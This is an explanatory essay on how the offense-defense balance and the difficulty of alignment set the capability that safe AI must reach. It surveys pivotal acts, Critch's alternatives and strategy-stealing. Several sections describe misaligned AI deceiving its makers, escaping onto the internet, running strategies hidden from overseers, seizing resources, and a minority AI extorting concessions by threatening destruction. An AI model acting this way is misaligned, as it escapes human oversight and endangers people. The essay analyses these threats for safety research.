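# How the balance between attack and defense sets the capability that safe AI must reach

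## What the offense-defense balance is and why it sets a target for safe AI

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war between states. AI safety researchers have borrowed it to study how capable one developer's safe AI must be to protect everyone from other developers' systems. Even if one developer carefully builds an AI system that tries to do what its operators intend, others may build systems that pursue their own goals or serve criminals and hostile governments.

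Byrnes (2022) gave an early, pessimistic answer in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Byrnes argued that in many scenarios well-behaved systems would fail to stop badly behaved ones, because attack may be easier than defense, resources are limited, and people may not trust even a good AI with the powers it would need for defense. Other researchers are more hopeful, and a good part of their disagreement with Byrnes is about how many resources defense requires. If protecting the world's computers and hospitals takes few resources compared with attacking them, a fairly modest AI could provide much of the protection needed. If it takes many, defenders may need AI much stronger than any the attackers have, and stronger AI is also harder to keep safe.

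### The balance in security studies

Much of the later work starts from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which explains why states that want only to keep what they have still end up arming against each other. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each has to protect itself, and the security dilemma is that many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

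Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attack or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Jervis then separated two questions that this definition combines. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with the forces that already exist, it is better to strike first or to wait.

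The relative cost of attack and defense matters mostly for arms races. Where defense has the advantage, a state can offset its rival's buildup with a smaller one. The rival then responds with a still smaller buildup, and the race dies down. The advantage of striking first matters more in a crisis, because if the first strike decides the war, fear of war alone gives a government a reason to start one.

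The questions about money and timing both apply to AI. The first becomes how much AI a defender needs, and the second becomes whether aligned AI can wait and repel attacks as they come or has to stop dangerous rivals before anyone switches them on. Eli Tyre writes in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that striking first is necessary only where a defender has no realistic way to hold off an attack, and that if defense is easier, building defenses makes at least as much sense as attacking first.

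Jervis left the balance without a single agreed measure, and critics later objected that nobody could define it or measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, replied with a ratio:

balance = cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the forces the defender has deployed

When the ratio is above 1, attacking costs more than defending and the situation is defense-dominant; below 1, it is offense-dominant. Analysts still use this framework. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda draw on it to assess how drones could help Taiwan, considering cost, territorial goals, how each side uses its forces and how close that use is to optimal. They find that drones can help the defender if Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine.

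If a defender has spent $10 million protecting a network and a successful attack on it would cost $30 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in favor of defense. An attacker with $20 million fails, but one with $40 million gets in, so a favorable balance doesn't guarantee safety. The size of the two budgets matters too. To be safe, the defender must spend the attacker's budget divided by the balance. Against an attacker with $60 million, that is $20 million at 3 to 1, $60 million at 1 to 1, and $120 million at 1 to 2. The cost of safety rises sixfold from the first case to the last, although the attacker's budget stays the same.

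This arithmetic simplifies by holding the ratio fixed as spending grows. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents models in which extra investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

### Whose balance, where and when

A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Course Correct argues against speaking of "the" offense-defense balance of a technology, as people often do when they say that biology favors attackers. Its example uses three invented countries. If Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace, attacking would cost three times as much as defending, a balance of 3 to 1. If it wants the whole country, Nationplace's small population has to spread itself thin, and the balance drops to 1 to 1. If Countryland attacks Stateground, whose coast lies open, the balance is 1 to 2. If Nationplace attacks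 Countryland, having built its whole army for attack, the balance is 1 to 6. The balance changes with the goal, the opponent and the direction of attack, even though nobody has invented a new weapon.

For rivals who might each attack the other, the essay multiplies the balances for the two directions. Here that gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, a compound balance that favors offense. Countryland is bad at attacking Nationplace but even worse at defending against it, so it has some reason to attack first. Nationplace is good at both and better at attack. Strengthening Countryland's border until the 1 to 6 balance becomes 1 to 1 would raise the compound balance to 3 and give both sides a reason not to attack, although the stronger border might change a third country's calculations for the worse.

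The numbers are made up, so they are not evidence of how far real balances diverge. They do illustrate why a claim about "the balance" should specify who is attacking whom, and for what. The compound version adds more for some threats than for others. With a lone terrorist, as the essay grants, the public is always the defender, so one direction is enough. With two rival states that have powerful AI, both directions matter because either state could attack the other.

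The balance also depends on the domain. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the same AI system can favor attackers in one application and defenders in another. They also treat society as a whole as the party under threat, whereas older work studied pairs of states. That suits a question about protecting everyone, but defenders within a society vary greatly in strength. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, contrast large technology companies, which pay for the best available security and can change their systems quickly, with "trailing-edge" organizations that run old software and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Both kinds of organization face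 the same attackers with the same tools, but a defensive technique improves the balance only for those that adopt it. An average across all organizations would therefore hide the most vulnerable ones.

The offense-defense balance also changes over time, and governments have misjudged it by relying on the previous war. Bismarck's short, cheap wars led European governments to expect that the next one would also favor the attacker. According to Jervis, those expectations helped push them toward war in 1914, when trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Britain and France then expected that advantage to last and relied on defense through the 1930s, while Germany looked for a way to overcome it.

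Tyre predicts that AI will greatly speed up shifts in the offense-defense balance. Armored knights dominated battlefields, and it took centuries for longbows and firearms to make them vulnerable. A new generation of AI that does science and engineering might make new kinds of weapons possible within months. This pace is conjecture, but if it is roughly right, any finding that defense has the advantage would need to be rechecked with every generation of AI, as would any target based on that finding.

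### What alignment settles and what it leaves open

The other half of the problem is the AI itself, and discussions of it usually start with intent alignment. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the stock example of a misaligned AI, one that wants the far future to contain a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

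The definition covers an AI's motives but not its ability. An AI that buys apples for H because it believes H likes apples is aligned even if H prefers oranges. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano allowed that an aligned AI might overlook a bad side effect, or even build a misaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So a developer who has solved alignment in this sense has an AI that is willing to defend against attacks, but must still check whether it is capable of doing so.

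The definition also doesn't specify who H is or what H wants. If H runs a criminal gang, an AI that works hard for the gang is aligned with H. Christiano deliberately defined alignment this way to separate getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is. Attacks can therefore come from misaligned AI or from AI that faithfully serves bad operators. Better alignment methods reduce the danger from misaligned AI, but by themselves they do nothing about bad operators and may even give them more dependable tools.

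### Requirement and ceiling

These pieces fit into a comparison between two levels of capability. The required capability is the lowest capability of aligned AI at which defenders can keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. The safe capability ceiling is the highest capability at which existing methods still keep AI aligned. The plan of protecting the world with aligned AI can work only if

safe capability ceiling ≥ required capability

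The offense-defense balance helps determine how capable safe AI must be, along with the strength of the attackers' own AI and the resources on each side. The difficulty of alignment determines how capable AI can become while remaining safe, for a given amount of research.

Suppose a developer can keep AI safe up to a capability of 60 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. If defense is easier than attack and protecting people requires a capability of 40, the developer has room to spare. If attack is easier and protection requires 80, the same developer with the same methods must either stop at 60 and be too weak to protect anyone, or go on to 80 and run an AI that may itself become the threat. If the developer could keep AI safe only up to 30, the plan would fail even if defense were easier. Researchers disagree about whether the offense-defense balance or the difficulty of alignment more often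 decides the outcome.

This inequality sets out an argument that usually appears in looser form, and nobody has proved it as a theorem. Both of its terms involve complications, one of which is converting money to capability. The classical ratio is in dollars, but the requirement is a level of AI ability, so the conversion depends on how far extra resources make up for weaker AI. Tyre illustrates this with two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many more drones the weaker one needs to match the stronger. If a few more are enough, defenders with plenty of money can use AI that is less capable than the attackers'. If no realistic number is enough, the requirement rises to at least the attackers' level.

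Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes an idea similar to the ceiling in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it can build and deploy safely. The "problem profile" is roughly the part of alignment's difficulty that developers can't change, such as which kinds of training make an AI scheme against its developers, or how much performance a developer loses by keeping the AI's reasoning readable. Developers differ in their safety ranges and in their caution, so a company that stays well within its own range may still have to defend against AI from a company that exceeded its range.

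Carlsmith's range is also wider than the ceiling as defined here, since it includes AI that is safe because it has few chances to do harm, whatever its motives. Carlsmith therefore counts hardening, which means making software, health systems and institutions harder to attack before an attack comes, among the ways to extend the range. Hardening also lowers the requirement, because it makes the defenders' job easier. The two sides of the inequality are therefore not independent, at least on this broader reading of safety, and the same spending on defenses can improve both.

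The inequality is necessary but not sufficient. A developer whose ceiling is high enough still has to reach the required level before an attacker does too much damage, and the people who most need protection have to adopt what the AI produces. Attack may also be so easy that no level of aligned AI capability reduces the risk enough.

Researchers give four main answers to how capable safe AI must be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, and others who share his outlook hold that only very powerful aligned AI could protect the world, because it would have to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building AI that destroys the world. A more hopeful view is that defenders can succeed with AI that only equals the attackers', as long as they keep the larger share of money, computing power and people. Others think AI near the level of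 human experts is enough if people use it in time. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls this period a "sweet spot", when AI can already radically improve safety work but cannot yet overpower humanity. Still others doubt that aligned AI of any strength would be enough, since attack might stay so much easier than defense that governments would also have to limit who can build or use dangerous AI.

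## The view that only very powerful aligned AI could protect the world

The argument that safe AI must be very capable starts from how long it would have to protect the world and how many people it would have to stop from building dangerous AI. An AI that guards one country's networks for a year does little good if a careless company elsewhere builds a dangerous AI the next year. Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons he expects AGI to kill everyone.

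He sets a low standard for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that completes one huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is pessimistic because of what that task would have to be and how dangerous any AI able to do it would be.

### Why a weak, safe system isn't enough

Yudkowsky's fourth point is that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker groups. If all the leading developers hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. He gives no data for the two years or the five developers. These numbers matter because a handful of developers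 could monitor one another in a way that hundreds could not.

In the fifth point he answers people who want to use AI only for tasks that seem safe. He argues that either the task requires a dangerous level of ability, or completing it doesn't stop a careless competitor (his usual example is Facebook AI Research) from destroying the world six months later. He compares building an AI limited to safe tasks to building a sponge, which is very safe but wouldn't stop the competitor either.

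So developers have to align an AI well enough to carry out a pivotal act, and do so while only one or a few of them have AGI. His usual example of such an act, in the sixth point, is "burn all GPUs". He doesn't advocate this, and he thinks aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly hard because the AI would have to work in a very complicated open environment. He uses the example to indicate a level of power, which he calls a "mild overestimate" of what it would take to keep anyone else from destroying the world in six months or three years. On this view, the required capability is slightly below that of an AI that could find and disable all the GPUs on Earth while their owners tried to stop it.

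A single attack wouldn't be enough either, according to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In a reply that appears among Chris van Merwijk's comments on the Alignment Forum, Bensinger argues that if a small country tried such an act, its AI project would have to survive being bombed in response and keep destroying new chips until humanity had worked out what to do next. He considers that much harder than stopping all GPUs for a year.

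Yudkowsky's seventh point is that there is no "weak pivotal act", something an AI could do to stop every other dangerous AI while being too weak to be a threat itself. He argues that people can't do this without AI because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. They would therefore need an AI that can do things they aren't close to working out, and such an AI would no longer be weak enough to be safe. Milder uses of AI, such as posting scientifically literate arguments on social media, wouldn't stop other developers.

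The step from "people can't do it now" to "only a superhuman mind could do it" needs more support than the list gives. People sometimes fail to do a thing because they lack the time, not because they don't know how. A hundred thousand copies of an AI no smarter than a good security engineer could do a great deal of work that people understand but will never get round to. It's doubtful, though, that such work could stop every other developer.

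*AGI Ruin* also explains why the same task would be hard to do safely. An AI can't rehearse a pivotal act a thousand times, because people would notice the failures. Developers would have to train it on safer tasks and rely on its good behavior carrying over to the dangerous one on the first attempt. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, a pivotal act requires a capability of 90, and AI can do serious harm above 50. Everything the developers learn below 50 then has to hold at 90, where they might not survive a mistake.

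The original definition of a pivotal act is broader than the GPU example suggests. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes it as covering actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and warns against stretching the term. The definition excludes a lot of useful work, including anything that only improves humanity's chances by a percentage point, but it doesn't require attacking anyone. One standard example is an AI that copies fifty researchers' minds into software and runs them 10,000 times faster, giving them decades or centuries to work on alignment while far less time passes for everyone else. Such an act would be easier to defend morally, but it would still take extremely capable AI, so it does little to lower the capability required.

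### When someone would have to act first

Tyre's essay on AGI conflict works out what would have to be true for a preemptive act to be necessary. Conflict between powerful AIs would have to settle on some means of attack that either favors offense or rewards intelligence over resources. That means would also have to be cheap or quiet to develop and use. In short, someone has to act first if

(offense-dominant or intelligence-dominant) and (cheap or quiet)

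There is little defense against a nuclear launch except the threat of retaliation, but nuclear weapons need scarce uranium and a complicated development program, so countries have been able to limit them to about nine states. If a small group could build a weapon that was just as hard to defend against, a ban would be almost impossible to enforce. Tyre thinks the only protection would then be to stop people from developing it.

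Defenders may also be unable to win when offense has no advantage, if extra resources can't make up for a less intelligent AI. Suppose that in Tyre's example of the two drone fleets, the less intelligent AI needs 1,200 drones to match an opponent's 1,000. Defenders who own most of the world's factories can build the extra drones. If it needs 100,000, they lose to almost any smarter opponent that gets a modest fleet. These drone counts are invented, and Tyre offers no measurements either. He suspects that the exchange rate between intelligence and resources changes as both sides become more intelligent, so defenders might learn little about later systems from a rate that held between today's.

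If the conditions don't hold, Tyre thinks many fairly well aligned AIs could defeat attacks by even the most powerful system, as long as that system isn't far ahead of the runner-up and the AIs don't collude. He believes the conditions probably do hold, mainly because an attacker can choose the domain that suits it best. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) relies on a similar assumption and adds that defensive AI has to obey the law, while hostile AI can ignore it.

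Nobody has shown that such a means of attack exists. Yudkowsky's main example is a technology that nobody has built, and van Merwijk asked for an argument that didn't depend on it and that used only existing amounts of computing power. Tyre allows that every sudden route to victory may be closed. A smarter AI might then win slowly, by making money and developing better products over months or years until it had more resources as well as more intelligence. That would still be dangerous, but it would give defenders time to notice and respond, so it is a much weaker reason to act first.

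A commenter on Tyre's essay proposed intervening later, once people can tell that an AI is hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. The task would then be to stop one known system rather than every possible builder, but success would depend on recognizing that system in time.

### Whether defenders need the attackers' abilities

Van Merwijk's *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* also sets a high requirement, but on different grounds. It holds that an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AIs it defends against if it is to defend indefinitely without itself damaging humanity's future. On this view, if a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe with certain resources, the defending AI should basically be able to cause the same catastrophe with the same resources.

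The main reason for this view is that attack and defense draw on the same knowledge. A criminal hacker and a security specialist both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks and look for weaknesses in them, and either could do the other's job if their motives changed. Defenders can sometimes wait for an attack and repair whatever it exposes, but not when a single failure would be disastrous.

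Van Merwijk adds that lopsided conflicts include smaller, more even ones in which both sides need the same skills. An occupying army and a guerrilla force fight very different wars, but when their soldiers meet in combat, both sides need marksmanship and coordination. If anything, the defender needs extra skills. For example, security services have to be able to win a gunfight with terrorists and also track suspects, which terrorists don't have to do.

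The essay includes its own counterexample. An attacker only has to find one weakness, while a defender has to make sure that there are none. But a general measure can sometimes remove a whole class of weaknesses, so the defender doesn't always have to find them one at a time. Formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that code behaves as specified, can do this, and writing such proofs takes very different skills from hacking.

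Van Merwijk describes the thesis as "not well argued for" and possibly too strong. The conclusion drawn from it, that weak AI can't defend against strong AI, also goes further than the thesis does. The thesis is about which kinds of ability a defender needs, and van Merwijk allows that the defender may need a higher or lower level of each than the attacker has. An AI with all the attacker's skills at a somewhat lower level, backed by many more computers and people, would satisfy the thesis and still be weaker than the attacking AI.

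The thesis better supports the claim that defensive AI will be dangerous to own. An AI that can find every weak point in a power grid could also help someone bring the grid down, so its developers need good alignment methods and good protection against theft even if it isn't superhuman. The thesis also gives a lower bound on the capability safe AI needs, at roughly the attacker's level. The strategy-stealing assumption, that humans with aligned AI can gain influence as effectively as misaligned AI with equal resources, gives an upper bound at about the same level.

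### Critch's objections

A developer with a well-aligned AGI might still be unable to carry out a pivotal act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will be too weak for anything as dramatic as disabling the world's GPUs. It would have to sabotage rival projects by conventional means and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. Yudkowsky wants the act to happen while few developers have AGI, but if progress is gradual, many may have it by the time anyone's is strong enough.

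In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch objects to the first group that builds a safe AGI intending to use it to shut down other AGI projects by force. He objects even though he accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.

He argues that a company with that plan has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and that other institutions won't want to work with them. As the company grows, its staff will start to distrust one another. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down. Rivals who hear of the plan from departing employees will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race to get AGI first. All of this can happen years before anyone has an AI capable of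 a pivotal act. The act itself would add the risk that the AI had been deceiving its makers.

Critch's alternative begins before AGI arrives. A company working towards AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity should have a way to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

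Critch developed the idea two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it. He quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak pivotal acts with approval but draws a different lesson from it. If no single act is both safe and strong enough, he argues, people shouldn't rely on a single actor for the whole change. Many actors can each make part of it without alarming everyone else, though he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

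### The replies to Critch

In the comments on Critch's second essay, Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the shutdown devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had picked "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such plan is.

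Other commenters doubted that anyone could build the detector. One that reacts too readily would shut down everyone's computers, and one that reacts too slowly would miss the rogue AI. A precise detector would either have to keep working without updates against AI that its designers had never seen, or get regular updates, which would give attackers another way in. A commenter with a background in secure hardware and software thought that careful design could deal with much of the hacking problem, but agreed that the system might fail to recognize a rogue AI. So the distributed version may need very capable AI too.

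Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act shouldn't make such acts harder to discuss, because that gives up on the cases where nothing else works. He also worried that every extra participant adds delay and another point of failure. Another commenter replied that such views come from a prior expectation of sharp turns, and that people who expect gradual change will put more faith in many small steps. Bensinger gave about a 2 to 5% chance that a pivotal process would be what saves the future, if anything does, and the other commenter gave about the same odds to a planned pivotal act.

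Another reply was that a lab's early intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would persuade its owners to make the right decision about whether to carry out a pivotal act. This doesn't address the harms Critch worries about most, because distrust and racing would cause them before there was an AGI to consult.

One commenter on Critch's first essay wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter said that most people who favor pivotal acts see the appeal of international action but don't believe anyone can persuade institutions to take it. Another asked why Critch accepted that other projects had to stop, and suggested that the leading project could instead use its AI to make people more resilient, deter attackers and help rivals reach compromises. This second commenter later conceded that safety takes time and money, so less cautious competitors might overtake a careful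 leader.

Critch liked a third commenter's description of a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having less of one means needing more of the other. At one extreme, someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support. At the other, someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Every realistic plan lies between these extremes.

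The required capability depends partly on how much governments cooperate. AI might only have to help inspectors if every major government agreed to inspections of its data centers, but it would have to overpower all of those governments if none agreed. Yudkowsky's estimate is high partly because he expects little cooperation.

### The view since 2025

In its recent publications, MIRI puts its hopes in cooperation between governments. It stated in 2025 that human extinction is the default outcome if governments don't halt AI development, and that its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI's governance researchers, compares several possible futures. In one, a national project builds advanced AI and uses it to take unilateral control of AI development worldwide, which is close to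 a pivotal act by a government instead of a company. The paper rejects this as an unacceptable risk, along with light regulation and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. The only future it doesn't reject is one in which countries build the ability to switch off dangerous AI work and then agree to halt it. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed such an agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking in May 2026.

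These statements fit the 2022 argument. Yudkowsky thought that nobody was on course to build an AI both strong enough and safe enough for a pivotal act. Anyone who still thinks so can't rely on aligned AI for protection, and the remaining option is the worldwide halt that he mentioned in his fourth point and didn't expect to happen. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* similarly concludes that, without a pivotal act, safety depends on regulation, and the remaining reasons to align a superintelligence are benefits such as curing disease.

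The older idea still has some support. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, considers a future in which new methods need little computing power and one system quickly pulls far ahead of all others. The outcome would then depend on whether that system was aligned. The post criticizes Yudkowsky's example for focusing on hardware and neglecting people and power, since people could replace GPUs that were destroyed. A halt would face a similar problem. Inspectors can find large data centers, but if dangerous AI needed only a little hardware, developers could hide it, and AGI itself would meet Tyre's condition that the threat be cheap or quiet.

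## The view that defenders with equal AI and more resources can hold

A misaligned AI is less frightening if it starts with 1% of the world's computers and money and everyone else has equally good AI. On this view, defenders need their aligned AI to keep pace with misaligned AI and their side to keep most of the resources, but they don't need a pivotal act or an AI far ahead of its rivals. Christiano made the best-known argument for this, called strategy-stealing, a name taken from the mathematics of board games.

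### Copying a rival in a game

In some two-player games, a short proof shows that the player who moves second can't have a guaranteed way to win. One example is five-in-a-row, in which players take turns placing stones on a board. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in this game, so the first player would also be certain to win. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

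The proof holds only if both players have the same moves available with the same results, and an extra move is never a disadvantage (*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety*, 2021). Chess fails the second condition because a player sometimes has to make a move that worsens their own position.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* uses a similar symmetry in games with many players. Each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed prize, so their shares always add up to 1. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, which means that only a player's action matters and not who the player is. Taylor proved that, if a coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, then for any whole number k above 1:

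a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average

In the case k = 100, 99 groups of humans face one misaligned AI. Each human group chooses its action exactly as the AI does, with the same odds if the AI chooses at random. By symmetry, all 100 players expect the same share, so the AI expects 1% and the humans expect 99% between them. The humans never have to learn the unknown fact. They don't have to coordinate either, so they have no common plan for a spy to steal. This helps because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

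The theorem guarantees a majority at most its proportional share, and guarantees smaller majorities less than that. A commenter found games in which a coalition of almost two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. Taylor also pointed out that real strategies depend on circumstances. For example, "buy the factory next door" means a different factory for each buyer, so the humans would have to copy how the AI turns its situation into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

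Taylor's theorem concerns the share of the future that humans keep on average. An average of 99% could mean that humans are certain to keep 99% of the future, or that they have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing all of it. The theorem treats these as equal, but anyone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe low would prefer the first.

### From players to resources

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. Humanity needs this flexibility because it is still working out what it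 wants, while the AI may know from the start that it wants paperclips.

Making money is the easiest strategy to copy. An aligned AI can do everything an unaligned AI would do to make money and send the profits to a different bank account. Other strategies, such as working with people who share your values, can be copied by a majority but not by a small minority, which has too few allies. The aligned AI doesn't have to watch its rival, because Christiano imagined it finding strategies with the same search and planning methods the rival used.

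He admitted that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and concluded that it isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. Many readers doubted even that. Of the 23 who recorded a probability on the essay's page, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. Byrnes, who is pessimistic about defense, gave 20%. The respondents were self-selected, so these numbers show only that the assumption is contentious among people who know the field.

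If the assumption holds, aligned AI has to match misaligned AI but doesn't have to beat it. How close the match must be depends on whether a shortfall occurs once or keeps compounding. Suppose there is an alignment tax, meaning that making AI safe reduces its performance, and aligned AI achieves only 80% as much with each unit of resources. Humans with 99 units then have the equivalent of about 79 against the misaligned AI's 1, which is still an overwhelming lead. But if the tax slows growth, so that human resources grow by 10% a year while the misaligned AI's grow by 30%, the misaligned AI would catch up in about 28 years. These figures are invented, but they show why competitiveness matters even when humans start with a large majority of resources.

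The assumption also takes for granted that defenders hold most of the resources. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep those resources. Shah was less sure how the world would reach that position, because the usual worry is that developers fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway, and most resources might then go to misaligned systems. The 99-to-1 split better fits a world that has mostly solved alignment but where an accident or a malicious group still produces a few dangerous AIs.

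### Where copying breaks down

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment the most important. If people can build smart AI but can't choose its goals, then building a smarter AI helps whoever likes the goals it happens to have, and nobody else can copy that strategy.

Several other failures involve destructive conflict. Taylor's theorem assumes a prize of fixed size, but a war can shrink it. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, because it doesn't want the world destroyed. Suppose the majority thinks there is a 60% chance that the minority would carry out its threat. If the majority refuses, it has a 40% chance of keeping its 99%, or 39.6% on average, so giving up half looks better. The minority's share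 would then rise from 1% to 50% without it having better AI. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is but could imagine it being a big deal.

Such threats are easier to make because humans have bodies. An AI that only wants paperclips can endanger people's health or the ecosystems they depend on without losing anything it values. Christiano noted that machines might instead be more vulnerable, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. A threat's value also depends on the offense-defense balance in its domain. If defenders can block an attack with little effort, threatening it wins few concessions.

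Reckless agents have a related advantage, because they can use productive technologies that more careful agents avoid as too dangerous. Christiano thought this mattered little because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Wei Dai, who commented on the essay, replied that some people want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, and could build AI that shares their goal. Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage.

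Other failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, observed that it may be easier to build AIs and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and to coordinate around goals that are simple. Misaligned AIs with goals they can state exactly might compromise and work as one efficient bloc, while people with vaguer values fail to form 99 equally efficient blocs. Christiano thought people could get most of the same benefit by dividing what they jointly produce, voting on how to use it, or holding lotteries for control of it. These remedies work best among people who already trust one another somewhat.

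People also want things other than influence over the future. If an AI with 1% of resources invests all of it and humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's 1% competes with 9.9%, and it ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano thought this would mostly be a one-time loss that a majority could partly reverse, for instance by taxing savings. Some people also refuse to use certain methods. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* emphasizes legal constraints on defensive AI. An AI that has to obey the law can't copy a plan that depends on breaking it.

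The rest of the list has less to do with attack and defense. Values may drift from one generation to the next. Companies and bureaucracies may come to pursue their own agendas. Someone could take over an AI that does "whatever Paul wants" by changing what Paul wants. Simple ideologies may persuade people more easily than subtle ones. Civilizations inside computer simulations might matter in ways that are hard to predict.

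Besides copying a small group's strategy, a large coalition can stop the group from doing something harmful, as Christiano pointed out. A government that can arrest a gang doesn't have to match its strategy. The 99% figure therefore understates what a majority could achieve if it is well organized and finds the group in time.

### Secret strategies and human oversight

In the comments, Wei Dai added "cryptic strategies" to Christiano's eleven failures, meaning long-term plans by an unaligned AI that the aligned AI can't observe or can't understand. Christiano's aligned AI finds good strategies for itself without needing to see its rival's. But it may still have trouble defending against a plan it hasn't noticed, because finding a good way to gain influence doesn't reveal which of many possible attacks somebody else is preparing.

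Wei Dai's main objection concerns the second half, which is harder. Christiano wanted AI to remain under human control, which means respecting what its users want now, including their wish to be able to correct it. But users sometimes fail to see why a subtle strategy is good. An AI that won't act without their understanding can't use such a strategy, even if it is clever enough to find it, whereas an unaligned AI can.

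Wei Dai gave the example of a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human can see that the opponent is taking up better positions, and can have an equally good AI as an assistant. If the human insists on choosing each move by their own judgment, the assistant's skill is mostly wasted. The human can play as well as the opponent only by letting the assistant make all the decisions.

Christiano replied that users wouldn't give such narrow instructions. They could ask an AI to make money and keep them in control of it, or just to gain influence for later use, and leave the method to the AI. If they believed that other agents were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve them best by gathering those resources too. Wei Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described AI that follows much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He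 suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training, not the finished system, which would learn from a still smarter overseer.

Their discussion suggested a possible middle way, in which people could judge a plan with help from other AIs without fully understanding it, much as a company director relies on two independent engineers to check a design. This would let defenders use strategies too complicated for any human to follow, but safety would depend on the AI advisers being honest and good at spotting errors. If they aren't, people have to choose between slower, simpler strategies and less control. Simpler strategies use less of the AI's ability, so defenders need a more capable AI, while giving up control lowers the highest capability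 at which their AI stays safe.

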